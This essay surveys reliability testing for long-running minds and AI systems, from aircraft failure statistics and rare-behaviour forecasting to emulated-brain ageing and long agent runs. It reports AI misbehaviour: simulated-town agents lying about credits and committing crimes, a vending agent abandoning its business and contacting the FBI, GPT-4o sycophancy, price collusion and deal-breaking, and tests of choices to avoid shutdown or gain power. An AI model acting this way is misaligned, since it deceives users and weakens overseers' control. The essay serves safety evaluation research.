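Engineers who build computers for aircraft faced the same statistical problem long ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of even one such failure in 30 years. A billion running copies of an AI system with the same failure rate would have one failure every hour on average.

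Two papers from 1993 explain why tests alone cannot demonstrate such rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers who test one unit until it fails should expect to wait about 1.14 million years. With 100 units, they would wait 11,415 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 units, 114 years. Even these figures are optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure gives a very uncertain estimate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

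Copying minds would remove the limit on the number of units available to test. Ten million copies would accumulate ten billion hours in about six weeks. However, the calculation holds only if the failure rate is constant. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the rate changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing. Their case against testing is therefore weakest when the rate is constant, and a mind that ages probably doesn't have a constant failure rate.

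Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program. Under these assumptions, after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more.

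For the canaries, t₀ is 30,000 mind-days. An observer who knew nothing else about the template would give even odds that a billion copies would produce their first failure within three seconds. That sounds absurd because real operators do know something else. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge openly. Different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice, and using a deliberately cautious upper limit in a later decision can backfire.

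Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. Before the test starts, that observer must already believe almost completely that the system will last a million hours. A record of earlier successes supports such a belief less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier templates had all aged well, the estimate for the eleventh would be 11/12, leaving an 8% chance of trouble in a template about to be copied into a billion minds. Even that estimate depends on the new template being similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software.

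They also explained why the faults left in old programs are rare. Frequent faults show up first, and programmers remove them. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The canaries' 30,000 mind-days come to 82 years. If a mind had a fault that rare, the canaries would have less than a 2% chance of triggering it, while a billion copies would trigger it about every two and a half minutes.

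Finding and repairing a fault does not restore confidence either, because the repair can introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be sure of a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. If canaries reveal a flaw and the operators edit the template, the count of clean mind-days should restart from nearly zero.

### Forecasting from near misses

A canary that refuses a dangerous request may have come close to accepting it, but a failure count doesn't record this. Operators who can measure how close it came may be able to forecast the worst case in a much larger population. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and their co-authors, tested this idea on language models. A model's replies to the same query vary. If a query leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, the query's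 "elicitation probability" is 0.001, even if the one reply a tester sees is a refusal.

The forecast works as follows:

1. Take a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the fraction of queries that score higher, and plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
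4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it. The highest score in 1,000 queries lies near the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds. Extending the line by two factors of ten gives the level that one query in 100,000 exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the plot is nearly straight for the Gumbel type.

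Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to make a model reveal how to produce the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

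In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, prevent its shutdown or copy it elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model's role, and they forecast how likely it was to choose that answer under the worst instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were artificial, and a model might behave differently in a real situation.

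No forecast extended to more than 1,000 times the sample size. One day of a billion copies is more than 30,000 times as much running time as a canary of 30,000 mind-days. Jones and colleagues expected the line to continue to larger scales, but checking this would have required millions or billions of queries.

The method also depends on measuring very small probabilities. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but ignores every other way of giving the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the chance of any harmful answer by asking five small models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most probable next word, but gave at least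 one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random samples per question. The corresponding figures for the safest model were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer samples. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of what is harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models (2026)* develops a method for models that can be queried only from outside, and applies it to answers that run too long or get stuck in repetition.

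Operators of digital minds could use repeated sampling too, because they can return a copy to a saved state and ask it the same question thousands of times. But small changes in wording can change the result. Angell and colleagues rephrased their questions without trying to trick the models, and one rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. An operator who tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the chance of a harmful answer to users who phrased the question differently.

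### Where extrapolation fails

A later test of the straight-line method was much less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. One example, chosen because the error was large, used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The actual highest probability was about 60 times the forecast, although the larger set was only about eight times the size of the sample.

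Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The points beyond the sample have to continue along the line, which is not true of every distribution, and the sample has to include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They demonstrated the second condition with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were strings that a program had optimised against that model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised strings, whereas a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The scores of the ordinary prompts lay along a line unrelated to the optimised strings, so no better way of drawing the line would have helped.

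To fix this, they retrained the model until its worst failures lay closer to the line. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. When they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, because training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it cannot prepare a model for a kind of trigger that nobody has thought of.

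Extrapolation is therefore useful when a failure has near misses that operators can measure, when the sample covers every important kind of situation, and when the later copies face the same mixture of situations. It doesn't help when a flaw gives no sign until its exact trigger arrives, as with the Zune players that worked normally on 30 December 2008 and froze the next day. Littlewood and Strigini saw this as the main difference between software and mechanical parts, since software usually fails because of a specific combination of events and not because some measurable stress has become too great. A mind with a hidden flaw that only one phrase sets off might behave perfectly otherwise, so its highest score among a million ordinary conversations would not help predict how it responds to that phrase.

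Forecasting failures that appear with age is a separate problem. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a few queries to many, but every query went to the model in the same fresh state. Their method can use a few canaries to estimate failures among many copies of the same age. To forecast a failure at three years from 30 days of data, operators would need a score that gets worse with age in a regular way, as the Patriot's clock error did.

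## How might an emulated brain change over a long subjective life?

Nobody has run an emulated human brain, so every account of how one would age is a forecast. Hanson gives the most detailed one. He expects emulated people to age mentally even though they have no bodies to wear out, growing more skilled for decades and then becoming less adaptable. If he is right, their risk of failure rises with age, and a short trial without failures shows little about their later lives.

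### Hanson's forecast

Hanson expects most working emulations to have a subjective age of 50 or more, which is where he expects productivity to peak, though the peak depends on the job. Part of his evidence, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, is research on when artists did their best work. Painters who worked by experiment peaked at about 46 to 52, and film directors who worked the same way peaked at 45 to 63. "Conceptual" painters, who plan a work before starting it, peaked at 24 to 34. He also expects emulations to become better colleagues in some ways as they age, because they will lie less, commit less crime and be more conscientious.

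Hanson argues that after emulations peak, further experience works against them, because a brain loses flexibility as it adapts to particular surroundings. Within "a subjective few centuries", he says, an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he estimated that a useful career would last perhaps one subjective century, and he gave a similar figure on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through roughly a century in the month the economy takes to double, and would then be too fragile to keep up with younger workers.

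These are rough guesses. According to Slate Star Codex, he expects the book's analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% regardless.

He forecasts obsolescence more than breakdown. An emulation retires because younger ones do the job better, and it can go on living at a slower, cheaper speed. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, mentions a harsher alternative, erasing emulations that can't support themselves.

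Rigidity may stay hidden in a canary trial as long as the work stays the same. An old copy in a familiar job might outperform every younger one until the job changes. Operators would therefore need to test old canaries on unfamiliar work.

### Why learning might make a mind rigid

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in ageing human and animal brains, as well as in software, product designs, species and single cells.

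His explanation distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. As a system grows, more content comes to depend on the architecture, and the architecture becomes harder to change. Eventually it is easier to start again. For a lawyer, a new statute might be content and the habits of reasoning that organise thousands of statutes might be architecture, though that example is an inference.

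Overcoming Bias' *More than death, fear decay* explains why repair is difficult. An owner can keep a car running indefinitely by replacing its parts because the parts are separate. When a complex system adapts, the changes rarely form separate, replaceable parts. Software designers sometimes reorganise old code to slow its decay, and a few report stopping it, but mostly in small, simple systems, in stable environments or with enormous effort.

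The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed with this idea, which he restated as a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time (Lemire, 2015). His counterexamples, which Overcoming Bias quotes, include the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds wrote it to run Unix on one type of PC, and after many years of heavy updating it runs much of the internet and is thousands of times more flexible. Lemire conceded that brains suffer from something like technical debt, the flaws that programmers leave in place after a hasty change because the program still works.

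Hanson replied that systems like Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem. When the environment demands a different architecture, engineers have to start over, which is probably why some companies are replacing Oracle's database. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much an emulation's world changes during its life. In Hanson's economy it changes quickly, and emulations running at less than 1,000 times human speed see their jobs change before their careers end. A mind in a steadier world might last longer, as Linux has.

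He also notes that some generalist species are an exception to his rule, having stayed adaptable over very long periods even though their members age. He thinks it more likely that preventing decay takes these species a lot of resources than that evolution has found an easy way to do it. A mind that stays flexible for centuries may therefore be possible but take a lot of resources to maintain. The software cases are weak evidence either way, because programmers choose each change to a program, whereas a brain changes with whatever happens to it.

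### Human ageing

Older people are an imperfect source of evidence because in humans the body ages as experience accumulates. *Cognitive Aging and Ability to Work*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, separates "fluid" intelligence, the brain's processing ability, from accumulated knowledge. Fluid intelligence declines with age, but workers' productivity generally doesn't, because knowledge makes up for the loss and most people have some fluid capacity to spare. The exceptions are workers with cognitive impairment and those whose jobs need very high fluid intelligence.

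Mental abilities also peak at very different ages. MIT reports that some components of fluid intelligence peaked as late as 40 in a study by its neuroscientists and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to the British Psychological Society, performance on a basic test of mental agility peaked at 18, visual working memory at 25, and vocabulary in the late 60s or early 70s.

PsyPost describes an attempt to combine abilities and personality into a single score. A version that included skills such as financial literacy and moral reasoning peaked between 55 and 60 and fell fairly sharply after 65. On that version, 85-year-olds scored about the same as 18-year-olds, but they scored far lower when intelligence tests had more weight. The peaks of both versions fit Hanson's figure of 50 or more. The later decline is much harder to apply to emulations, because people's bodies are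 failing at that age.

Researchers disagree about why older people respond more slowly. One explanation is that the brain loses tissue with age. In 2014 the linguist Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued that much of the apparent decline is a side effect of knowing more. They trained computer models of learning on increasing amounts of language. The models with more experience did worse on some standard tests, much as older adults do, although nothing in them had decayed.

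If people slow down with age because their brains decay, an emulation that doesn't simulate dying cells might stay as quick as it was on the day of the scan. If they slow down because they accumulate knowledge, the emulation would slow down as it learned. Human data can't easily settle which explanation is right, because people's brains age as they gain experience.

Old scientists often resist new theories, which Hanson's account would attribute to rigid minds. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias thought that falling energy and memory, together with a lifetime's investment in the old theory, explained this well enough without "rot". An emulation might escape the loss of energy, but it would still have that investment.

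Averages may also mislead because the emulated people would be unusual. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, objected that Hanson predicts emulations' behaviour from that of typical humans, yet says employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan expected employers to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life. His objection applies to ageing too, though it isn't specifically about that. Operators who copy one person a billion times need to know how that person ages, and an average of thousands of others is a poor guide.

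There are no data on humans older than about 120. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 aged 122. An emulation scanned at 50 that then worked for a subjective century would have 150 years of memories. It could have psychological problems that no human has lived long enough to develop.

An emulation might also face long isolation, which people have tried only for short periods. In the Mars-500 experiment, which ended in 2011, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that two of them had no noticeable psychological trouble, one had persistent insomnia, and another reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. If a template came from the man with insomnia, most of its copies might sleep badly.

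### Memory that fills up

An emulated brain has a fixed number of connections unless its software adds more, so its capacity for memories is finite. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person retains roughly a billion bits over a lifetime. The brain has more than 100 trillion connections, so there may be room for many lifetimes of memories. But nobody knows how efficiently the brain uses its connections, and memories that share connections can interfere with each other long before the brain reaches its capacity.

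Physicists worked out how accumulating memories can cause sudden failure in a simple model, the Hopfield network. Each unit in the network connects to every other, and a memory is a pattern of units that are on or off. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connections between units in the same state and weakens the others. All memories share the same connections, so each new one adds a little noise to the recall of earlier ones. For random patterns, a large network can hold about 0.138 memories per unit. Just below that limit, it recalls each pattern with fewer than 2% of the units wrong, but just above it, nearly all the memories, old and new, become unrecoverable at once.

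Suppose such a network has 10,000 units and stores one new pattern an hour. It reaches its limit of 1,380 patterns on day 58. In a 30-day trial, it would work almost perfectly.

People forget gradually rather than all at once, which suggests that the brain has some way of avoiding the collapse. One known way is to cap the strength of each connection. In 1986 the physicist Giorgio Parisi showed that a network with such a cap keeps learning indefinitely and loses its oldest memories instead. An emulation would have to reproduce whatever plays this role in a real brain, and if its designers missed it, the error might not show until the memory was nearly full. A brain is far more complicated than a Hopfield network, so this is a possible failure, not a prediction.

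### Slow processes that an emulation leaves out

In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson lists the requirements for building an emulation: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how every type of brain cell processes signals. Signals between neurons last milliseconds, and an engineer can compare a model with a real cell in an afternoon. Other brain processes take days, months or years.

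Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation ranks possible emulations by how much detail they simulate. Most participants in the workshop behind it expected the necessary level to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that track chemical concentrations inside cells. Protein concentrations and gene expression, the process by which cells make proteins from their genes, are included only at the next level of detail. But the brain needs new proteins to form lasting memories, so an emulation at the levels those participants favoured would need some substitute for gene expression. Without one, it might think normally but fail to retain what it learned.

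Sandberg and Bostrom considered the growth of new neurons in adults, which takes weeks. They judged that designers could probably ignore it if the emulation had to work faithfully for only a few days and didn't need to form long-term memories. Such a shortcut is reasonable for an early experiment, but it becomes a latent flaw if someone later uses the same software to run a mind for 50 years.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, also adjust slowly. In laboratory cultures, neurons that fire too much or too little for a day or two change the strength of all their incoming connections until their activity returns to normal. Learning works against this correction, because neurons that fire together strengthen their connections and so fire together more often. An emulation without the slow correction might become more and more active until it had something like a seizure. How long that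 would take depends on how fast the mind learns.

An emulated brain has no body to supply it with hormones, so its designers would have to simulate them or fix them at normal levels, and a fixed level might look harmless for a long time. Similarly, people who stop absorbing vitamin B12 usually feel well at first, because the liver stores enough for several years, but they may develop nerve damage much later. An emulation's software could also leave out something else whose absence takes years to matter.

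Current brain models can't reveal such omissions because they are too simple. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, built from its wiring diagram. It correctly predicted which neurons help the fly start feeding when it tastes sugar. But each simulation covered only about a second of activity, and the connections had fixed strengths, so the model couldn't learn or age.

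### Errors that add up

Even if the designers leave nothing out, they have to approximate. Suppose the emulation's rule for learning strengthens each connection by 0.01% too much every subjective day (an invented figure). The error compounds, so after d days the connection is 1.0001^d times its correct strength. If the daily error were the same size but equally likely to strengthen or weaken the connection, most of it would cancel out, and the typical deviation would grow only with the square root of d.

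| Subjective time | Strength if the error always goes up | Typical deviation if the direction is random |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.003 times the correct value | 0.05% |
| 3 years | 1.12 times | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 6.2 times | 1.4% |
| 100 years | 39 times | 1.9% |

Random errors may be harmless for a very long time. They would soon make the emulation act differently from how the original person would have acted at that moment, but so would a small change in circumstances, and the emulation only needs to behave as that person might. A consistent bias is much more dangerous, as it was for the clock of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, and it is almost undetectable within a 30-day window.

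Unlike doctors, operators could read the strength of every connection exactly and look for a trend. But they would need to know what the strengths should be, which is hard because a healthy brain changes its connections all the time. If the emulation included neurons' slow self-correction, that process might remove much of the bias before anyone noticed. The table shows what happens without that correction.

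### Replacing old copies

Hanson forecasts that most emulations will never grow old because they will be "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire before the day is over. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon whose employer deletes each copy when it gets tired and starts another from the same rested state.

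The drawback is that spurs forget what they learn. An Econlib reader asked why anyone would leave an emulation running after it had finished its task. Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Long-lived copies are therefore likely to hold the jobs where experience matters most, which are also the jobs where a late failure could do the most damage.

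Restarting an emulation from a saved state doesn't make its mind young, because a copy of a template scanned at 50 has the flexibility of a 50-year-old. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to use young people, who learn more easily. His summary of the book on Overcoming Bias says that individual emulations become fragile and, after a few subjective centuries, must be replaced by copies of fresh scans of young humans.

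In his 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman examined who would accept such a life. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. They would let their owners delete them and start fresh copies in their place, which would give them an economic advantage over emulations that insisted on surviving.

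If Shulman is right, competition would select people for their willingness to end early and would reveal little about how well they age. Few copies would live long enough to show a late flaw, and those few would be poor evidence about the next template, which would be a scan of a different person's brain.

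## What do long runs of today's AI systems show that short tests miss?

Emulated brains do not exist yet, but companies and researchers already run AI systems for days or weeks and can study the failures that appear late in a run. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that a program calls repeatedly so they can use software tools to pursue a goal. The model file does not change during a run, but the transcript, the agent's notes and the state of its work do. Late failures therefore usually come from accumulated exposure rather than from reaching a fixed age.

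### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same buildings, roles, rules and starting resources, and differed only in the language models behind the agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four.

The town had more than 40 places and over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall. The weather and news came from the real world. Each agent kept a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, and these lasted for the whole run. Agents could die if they ran out of energy, and the others could vote to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings.

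In the table, a crime is a punch, theft or arson that an agent carried out. A verified deception is a false claim that the town's records contradict.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days in its own town | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town | Verified deceptions, own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5 |
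| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, but they committed hardly any crimes. They did not coordinate and never cast a vote. Operators who watched only for rule-breaking would have judged that population acceptable. All ten Gemini agents survived, although their crimes kept rising at a nearly steady rate until the end. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived.

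The Claude town looked the healthiest. Its agents committed no crimes, voted 332 times on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to the town's constitution. But they also engaged in the most verified deception. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed it still had credits.

To find these cases, Akkil and colleagues had another language model read every logged action, then checked each suspicion against the ledger and other records. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 suspected deceptions in the mixed town, partly because the model had marked true reports of theft and arson as fabrications. They also set aside 11 cases in the Claude town that belonged to two experiments in which the agents used deception as a declared method.

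The comparison is a little unfair to the Claude agents, because the Grok agents died sooner and had less time to deceive anyone. Ten Claude agents lived for 15 days each, which makes 150 agent-days and 0.12 verified deceptions per agent-day. The Grok agents had at most 40 agent-days, so their rate was at least 0.10. On this measure the two towns were about equally dishonest, and the Gemini town, with 5 deceptions in 150 agent-days, was much more honest. For a canary trial, the Claude town shows that a clean record on one measure is little evidence of a clean record on another, since counting punches and fires would have missed the false pleas for credits.

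Akkil and colleagues also report that agents behaved differently when they shared a town with agents from other models, which they call normative drift. The clearest case is Grok, whose crime rate was about a tenth as high in the mixed town as in its own. Timing may explain part of this difference, since the rate for Grok's own town comes from a population that destroyed itself in four days. The evidence that Claude agents got worse is thin, consisting of three crimes in 8,168 actions.

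Copies of the same model also behaved very differently from one another. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes and the third committed three. An operator who had run a single Gemini agent as a canary could easily have watched the calm one. An operator who had run Grok canaries only among themselves would have seen behaviour that largely disappeared among other models. Conversely, a template that behaves well among its own copies could behave badly among other models.

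This is one study, and Emergence AI built the platform, ran the experiment and scored it. The published figures describe one run per town. The company ran each setup several times and says the broad outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. To save money, it used smaller or faster models, so the vendors' best models might behave differently. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not a ranking.

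One result supports using short trials. Small differences on the first day grew, the crime counts separated within the first week, and by then each town's outcome was essentially settled. Operators could predict much of what follows from a week of watching canaries if this were generally true, but the experiment doesn't establish that. A week was nearly half of its length, and the researchers identified the early signs after they knew the outcomes. Nobody tested a forecast made from the first week. In the mixed town, the crime count rose quickly and then levelled off, so extending the first week's trend would have predicted too many crimes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the Claude town would still have been stable on day 60.

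### A simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can keep doing simple tasks properly for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices, collecting the cash and paying a small daily fee. Each step is easy, but according to *The Agent Board* (2026), a full run takes more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

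Performance often got worse during a run, and results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, started with $500 and ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. In one run, it wrongly believed a delivery had already arrived, failed to restock the vending machine, and decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI. Every model went off course in similar ways in some runs, and rarely recovered.

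The researchers found no clear link between when the business failed and when the model's context window filled up, although memory loss had seemed the likely cause. The context window is the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once, and in a long run the earliest messages drop out of it. Without a clear link, an operator couldn't choose a safe observation window by working out when an agent's context window would fill up and waiting a little longer.

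Andon Labs, which made the test, has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs for a full simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. An unsigned web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, says a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with older text trimmed automatically once it exceeds 69,000 tokens. It also says the best models used their tools consistently to the end. That would be a clear improvement on 2025, but the source is weak.

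Recent models earn much more than the early ones. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three newer models ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in the ordinary version of the test. These models still fall far short of that, though the comparison is rough because they had rivals on the same street. The gap probably comes more from poor business judgement than from agents losing track of what they are doing.

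An average score can hide rare breakdowns, which matter most to an operator who plans to make many copies. If one run in ten ended in a breakdown, five runs would all go well 59% of the time. By the same 95% standard as for the canaries, five good runs rule out only failure rates above 45%. The newer scores are evidence that typical long runs have improved, but they are weak evidence about the worst run in a thousand. If a billion copies each did one run, about a million runs would be that bad.

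### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to all its users after a trial on a small group had gone well. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

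OpenAI's standard tests of the update's skills and behaviour generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among those it used to decide on a launch, and it released the update because of the users' response.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

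Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change could have passed a separate trial.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy a flattering answer and rate it highly, while any harm, such as a bad decision or growing dependence on the model, comes later.

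The model flattered people from the first conversation, so the flaw was not latent. The trial missed it because it measured the wrong thing. A longer trial with the same ratings might have made the update look even better, since the flattery raised the score. Google's canary system checks whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one, and by the measures OpenAI had chosen, this version was better. Full release exposed the problem within three days, probably because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and many of them noticed and complained.

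OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user data looks good. It also planned an earlier test phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback. These changes add more kinds of observation to a trial, but the company did not say it would make its trials longer.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Each new conversation with a chatbot starts from the same model file, so the length of the conversation works as a kind of age. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone who mentions suicidal thoughts to a crisis line at first, but after many messages over a long time it might give an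 answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

A test with one message per conversation can't find this fault, however many conversations the testers run, because each copy has only just started running.

OpenAI then began to test long conversations directly. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a new set of long conversations, modelled on real ones and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. Because the cases were deliberately hard, the remaining failures don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

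The tests used a shortcut, which OpenAI explained for a later model. Its offline tests mostly use very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain bad answers from older models. The testers give the model this history and check whether it continues in the same way. This lets them see how a copy behaves late in a long conversation without running the whole conversation first. The shortcut works for a chatbot because the text contains everything that has happened to the copy. But the history comes from other models, and the tested model might start to fail in a way that none of them did.

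In May 2026 OpenAI reported more progress on cases in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company still called the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

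Agents that work alone for long periods raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one such model, in limited internal use, behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. The company therefore paused access until it had better tests and monitoring.

### Measured drift and projected drift

Engineers often say that agents "drift", meaning that their behaviour gradually moves away from what the user asked for. The most alarming figures come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which presents them as projections from a simulation. In drifting systems, the task success rate falls by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and people have to intervene 3.2 times as often.

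He simulated 847 business workflows, such as writing reports or checking transactions, with 5 to 1,847 interactions each. The simulated agents had characteristics modelled on GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems, and the labels for right and wrong answers also came from the simulation, so the results depend heavily on its assumptions. The 42% compares workflows that drifted badly with workflows that stayed stable, so it is not the average decline. In the simulation, tests shorter than 50 turns caught only a quarter of eventual drift cases, which would be strong evidence for long observation windows if it had been measured in real agents.

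Rath's explanation for the drift is still plausible. An agent's own output becomes part of its later input, so one needlessly long reply can lead to another. In his simulation, this feedback made the decline speed up.

In tests, AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They gradually lengthened the tasks by adding necessary actions or chaining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions did not make a task count as longer.

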